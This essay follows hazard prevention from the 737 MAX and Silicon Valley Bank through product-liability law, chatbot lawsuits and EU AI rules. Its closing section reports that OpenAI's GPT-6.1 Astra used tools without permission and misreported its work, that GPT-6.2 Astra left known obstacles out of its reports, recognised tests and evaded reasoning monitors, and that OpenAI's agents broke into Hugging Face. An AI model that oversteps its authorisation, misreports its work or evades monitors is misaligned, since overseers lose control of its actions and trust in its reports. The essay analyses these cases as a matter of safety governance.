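Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't change the copies others have downloaded. It can release a safer version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep using it. Even limited distribution is risky. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. A developer who wants to filter dangerous knowledge out of an open-weight model therefore has to do it before release, when it has the least evidence of how people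 will use the model.

Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies that they can still correct after discovering a mistake. For AI, this favours running a model on the company's own computers for some time before publishing its weights. But the delay also postpones the benefits of publication, which lets outside researchers study the model more thoroughly and prevents any company from taking it away from people who rely on it.

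Some early changes don't require a detailed forecast. Bliss and colleagues give the example of a program that collects personal data only if the user agrees. Thieves who break into the company's database will find less in it, even if nobody foresaw how they would get in. But a company that makes money from personal data has a reason to reject this design, however good the forecast is.

### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

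On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A new system called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

On 7 November, the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual on how to counter these movements. In December, it estimated the remaining risk at about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, with more than 2,900 deaths, if nobody corrected MCAS, according to the final report of the House of Representatives' transport committee, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing prepared new software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian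 Airlines 737 MAX crashed after another sensor fault triggered MCAS, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after many other countries had done so.

The forecast may have seemed less alarming over a few months than over the life of the fleet. It assumed about 4,800 aircraft and 45 years of flying, or 216,000 aircraft-years. Fifteen crashes in that time is one per 14,400 aircraft-years. Fewer than 400 aircraft were in service that winter, so they flew for at most about 100 aircraft-years in three months. A rough estimate of the chance of a crash in that period is therefore

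$$\frac{100}{14{,}400} \approx 0.7\%$$

The FAA didn't present its forecast this way, but the calculation shows how a regulator could accept the risk for a short time and still consider the fault serious.

The result also depends heavily on how many crews are assumed to respond correctly. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, said at a hearing in December 2019 that the analysis had assumed 99 out of 100 crews would do so within ten seconds, amid confusing alarms. If half the crews had failed instead of one in a hundred, the expected number of crashes in those three months would have been 50 times as high, about 0.35. The Ethiopian crew switched off the motor that MCAS used to push the nose down, as the instructions required, but then could not correct the aircraft's angle by hand.

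The eventual redesign compared the two sensors, stopped MCAS from activating repeatedly, and limited how far it could move the nose. The aircraft had always carried both sensors, so Boeing could have compared them from the start. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020. Until then, only grounding it could eliminate the hazard, but the FAA had relied on a manual instead.

Boeing also had a financial reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. The House committee found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the 737 MAX required pilots to train in a simulator. A new system that pilots had to learn about would have made that requirement more likely. In 2017, Boeing discovered that the alert for disagreement between the two sensors didn't work on most of the fleet, and planned to fix it in 2020.

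### Organisations that know about a hazard

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that such cases are typical. Its title refers to *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety, and to AUC, a common measure of how well a model classifies things. The paper reviews disasters in aviation, nuclear power, finance and other fields, and concludes that people often knew about the hazard beforehand but didn't act on it for organisational, political or economic reasons.

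Business pressure reportedly led Boeing to suppress many safety activities on the 737 MAX. The company told regulators that MCAS's record on a military tanker was sufficient evidence of its safety, although the 737 MAX version differed in important ways. AI developers make the same mistake if they rely on a model's record from before it was retrained, except that Boeing knew what had changed.

In another case, the risk department at Silicon Valley Bank ran a stress test and found that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bond portfolio. The result was unwelcome, so the department changed the assumptions in its model and discarded a useful forecast. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and its customers withdrew so much money that it collapsed.

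A company can also avoid making such a forecast. Bliss and colleagues call many harms from computing "willfully unforeseen" because nobody did a proper analysis, which would have revealed them. They blame companies that reward employees for writing code but not for considering its wider effects, and developers who have little contact with the people their products affect.

Kroll and colleagues recommend assigning some employees to look for ways a system could fail. They warn that these critics will achieve little if they lack information, independence or influence. For example, engineers warned repeatedly against launching the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather, but commercial and political pressure prevailed and the shuttle exploded. A company can reduce this problem by deciding in advance which warnings will stop a launch, so that critics don't have to argue for stopping it again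 as the deadline approaches.

These cases show that better forecasting alone wouldn't have prevented the failures. They don't establish how much each organisational cause contributes, because Kroll and colleagues mostly chose organisations that had disasters, and plenty of others with impatient managers and strict deadlines presumably had none.

Kroll and colleagues also claim that AI research and development "under-attend" to designs that eliminate the hazard. They argue that AI developers mostly try to improve the model, test it for known failures, or add filters and monitors, and then assume that making a component safer makes the system safer. They base this on a list of common approaches, not a count. The claim is plausible for products, since companies have published little evidence that they use designs such as CaMeL. It is less convincing for research, where filtering training text,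 CaMeL and MONA all aim to remove a hazard or an incentive. But filtering training text and MONA change only the model, so in Kroll and colleagues' view neither could make a whole product safe.

### The duty to choose a safer design

Companies have a stronger reason to redesign a product if they must pay for the harm that the redesign would have prevented. In the United States, an influential summary of the law, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), treats a product's design as defective if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks of harm, and leaving out that alternative made the product not reasonably safe. The *Restatement* isn't binding law, and some states use other tests, such as whether a product is as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.

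The word "reasonable" requires courts to weigh costs against benefits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an email assistant with a million users causes 100 leaks a year, each doing $5,000 of harm. Compulsory approval would prevent half of them, saving $250,000, and would cost users $200,000 worth of time. Removing the send function would prevent all of them, saving $500,000, but would cost users $10 million worth of convenience. A court that accepted these figures could find the design defective because it lacks compulsory approval, but probably not because it can send email. The test can therefore require less than the hierarchy of controls recommends. It does give design priority over warnings, since a company can't defend itself by warning of a risk it could reasonably have designed out.

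A claimant would find it easier to propose compulsory approval than a retrained model, because anyone can describe an approval screen and estimate its cost. To show that different training would have made the model safer without making it much less useful, the claimant might need the weights, the training data and a lot of computing power. For a hosted model, the company controls all three.

American courts have begun to consider such claims about chatbots. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, after her 14-year-old son took his own life. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as a lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas the chatbot expressed. In January 2026, Character.AI, Google and several families, including Garcia's, told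 courts they had agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether Character.AI should have chosen a safer design.

The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in California in August 2025 after his suicide. They claimed that ChatGPT's design was defective, partly because it let conversations about self-harm continue. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that Raine had misused ChatGPT. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November.

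Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, while it was facing lawsuits. American federal courts generally don't accept a later safety measure as proof that the earlier design was defective, because companies might otherwise avoid making improvements. Claimants can still use the measure to show that a change was feasible if the company denies it.

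### Who could have foreseen the behaviour

Legal responsibility also depends on who could have foreseen the harm. Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that courts should not expect ordinary users to foresee what an AI system will do. People predict one another by imagining what others think and want, which works fairly well because they have similar bodies, cultures and experiences. They predict a fluent chatbot the same way, and can be badly wrong. One of Rane's examples is an experiment in which Claude ran a small office shop and stocked it with tungsten cubes.

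Developers can learn about a model's behaviour by testing it, and they know from experience that it will sometimes surprise them. But they have little incentive to look for harmful behaviour or to publish what they find. If companies were liable only for harms they knew about, a developer could reduce its liability by testing less. Rane therefore wants courts to ask what each party should have known as well as what it did know. Courts would presume that AI behaves less predictably than people, and a company could rebut this with published analyses of its model's behaviour and realistic tests by independent experts.

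Rane draws on existing law, which imposes stricter standards on a party that knows more. A manufacturer may be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care, partly because it knows far more about the product than the buyer does. But juries may still divide the blame. After a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, the company argued that the driver should have been paying attention. Rane writes that the jury was unconvinced, but in August 2025 it assigned two-thirds of the responsibility to the driver and one-third to Tesla.

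The argument works best for strange behaviour that only testing would reveal. Many harms are easier to foresee, even if nobody could have predicted the model's exact words. A user who lets an assistant send email without asking can expect it to contact the wrong person occasionally, and the developer of the health-care software could have seen from its training target that it would underestimate Black patients' needs. If courts treated all AI behaviour as unpredictable, developers might more easily excuse harms that were obvious from the design.

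### European rules

The EU's AI Act requires companies to consider the design of a high-risk AI system before anyone is hurt. Under Article 9, the provider has to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and eliminate or reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible. It has to add other controls, where appropriate, for risks it can't eliminate, and give the organisations that use the system the information they need. Any remaining risk must be acceptable.

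This resembles the hierarchy of controls, but the first step allows reduction as well as elimination. A company could therefore comply by making a harm rarer, even if a different design would remove the hazard. The article also applies only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. It would usually not cover an ordinary email assistant, even though the assistant might read somebody's medical letters.

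Companies were due to comply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a later law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but doesn't have to prove negligence or propose an alternative design. A court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if the technology makes this too difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

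The directive also reflects how easily companies can change hosted software. A manufacturer usually escapes liability if the defect probably didn't exist when the product entered the market. It loses this defence if the defect results from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, while the product is under its control. A developer that could correct its email assistant in a day may therefore be liable for failing to do so. Someone who publishes software for free, outside any commercial activity, is exempt.

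The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost or corrupted personal data. A privacy violation is not enough by itself, so a person whose medical letter leaked would have no claim under it unless the leak also caused one of these harms. They might still have a claim under data-protection law.

A manufacturer can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, unless national law removes this defence. The manufacturer's own ignorance is not enough, so it cannot use the defence if it skipped a test that would have revealed the defect.

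### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

If developers can't remove a hazard in time, they can withhold the system. OpenAI did this on 28 September 2026 with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

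Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that GPT-6.1 Astra showed more of what OpenAI called deceptive behaviour, and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users about its work. It sometimes used external tools or services without asking, even when this could be unsafe.

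Jain described the problem as a trade-off. OpenAI had tried to reduce "model laziness", in which a model stops before it has finished a task. A model that keeps working when it meets an obstacle is more useful, but some obstacles are meant to stop it. The developer has to train it to distinguish, for example, a broken link from a permission the user has deliberately withheld. Anthropic faced a similar choice when it left the exercises in accepting failure out of Mythos 5's training.

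OpenAI kept the underlying model. It planned to look for the root cause of the problems and to use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Florida's attorney general wanted a court to go further and stop the company from training new models without independent oversight.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had scrapped the earlier version to establish stronger safeguards. The delay was short, but it hurt a company that was raising money and competing closely with Anthropic. Boeing and the FAA faced a similar decision after the Lion Air crash, with far more evidence of harm, and kept the 737 MAX in service.

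The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it described its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception". Leaving out obstacles is similar to a fault that helped stop the release of GPT-6.1, although it may be less severe. The comparison is with GPT-6 rather than GPT-6.1, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI improved the model it had withheld.

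GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both findings make its good results harder to trust. Withholding a model protects customers while the developer works on such problems, but the developer's tests can still cause harm outside the company, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.
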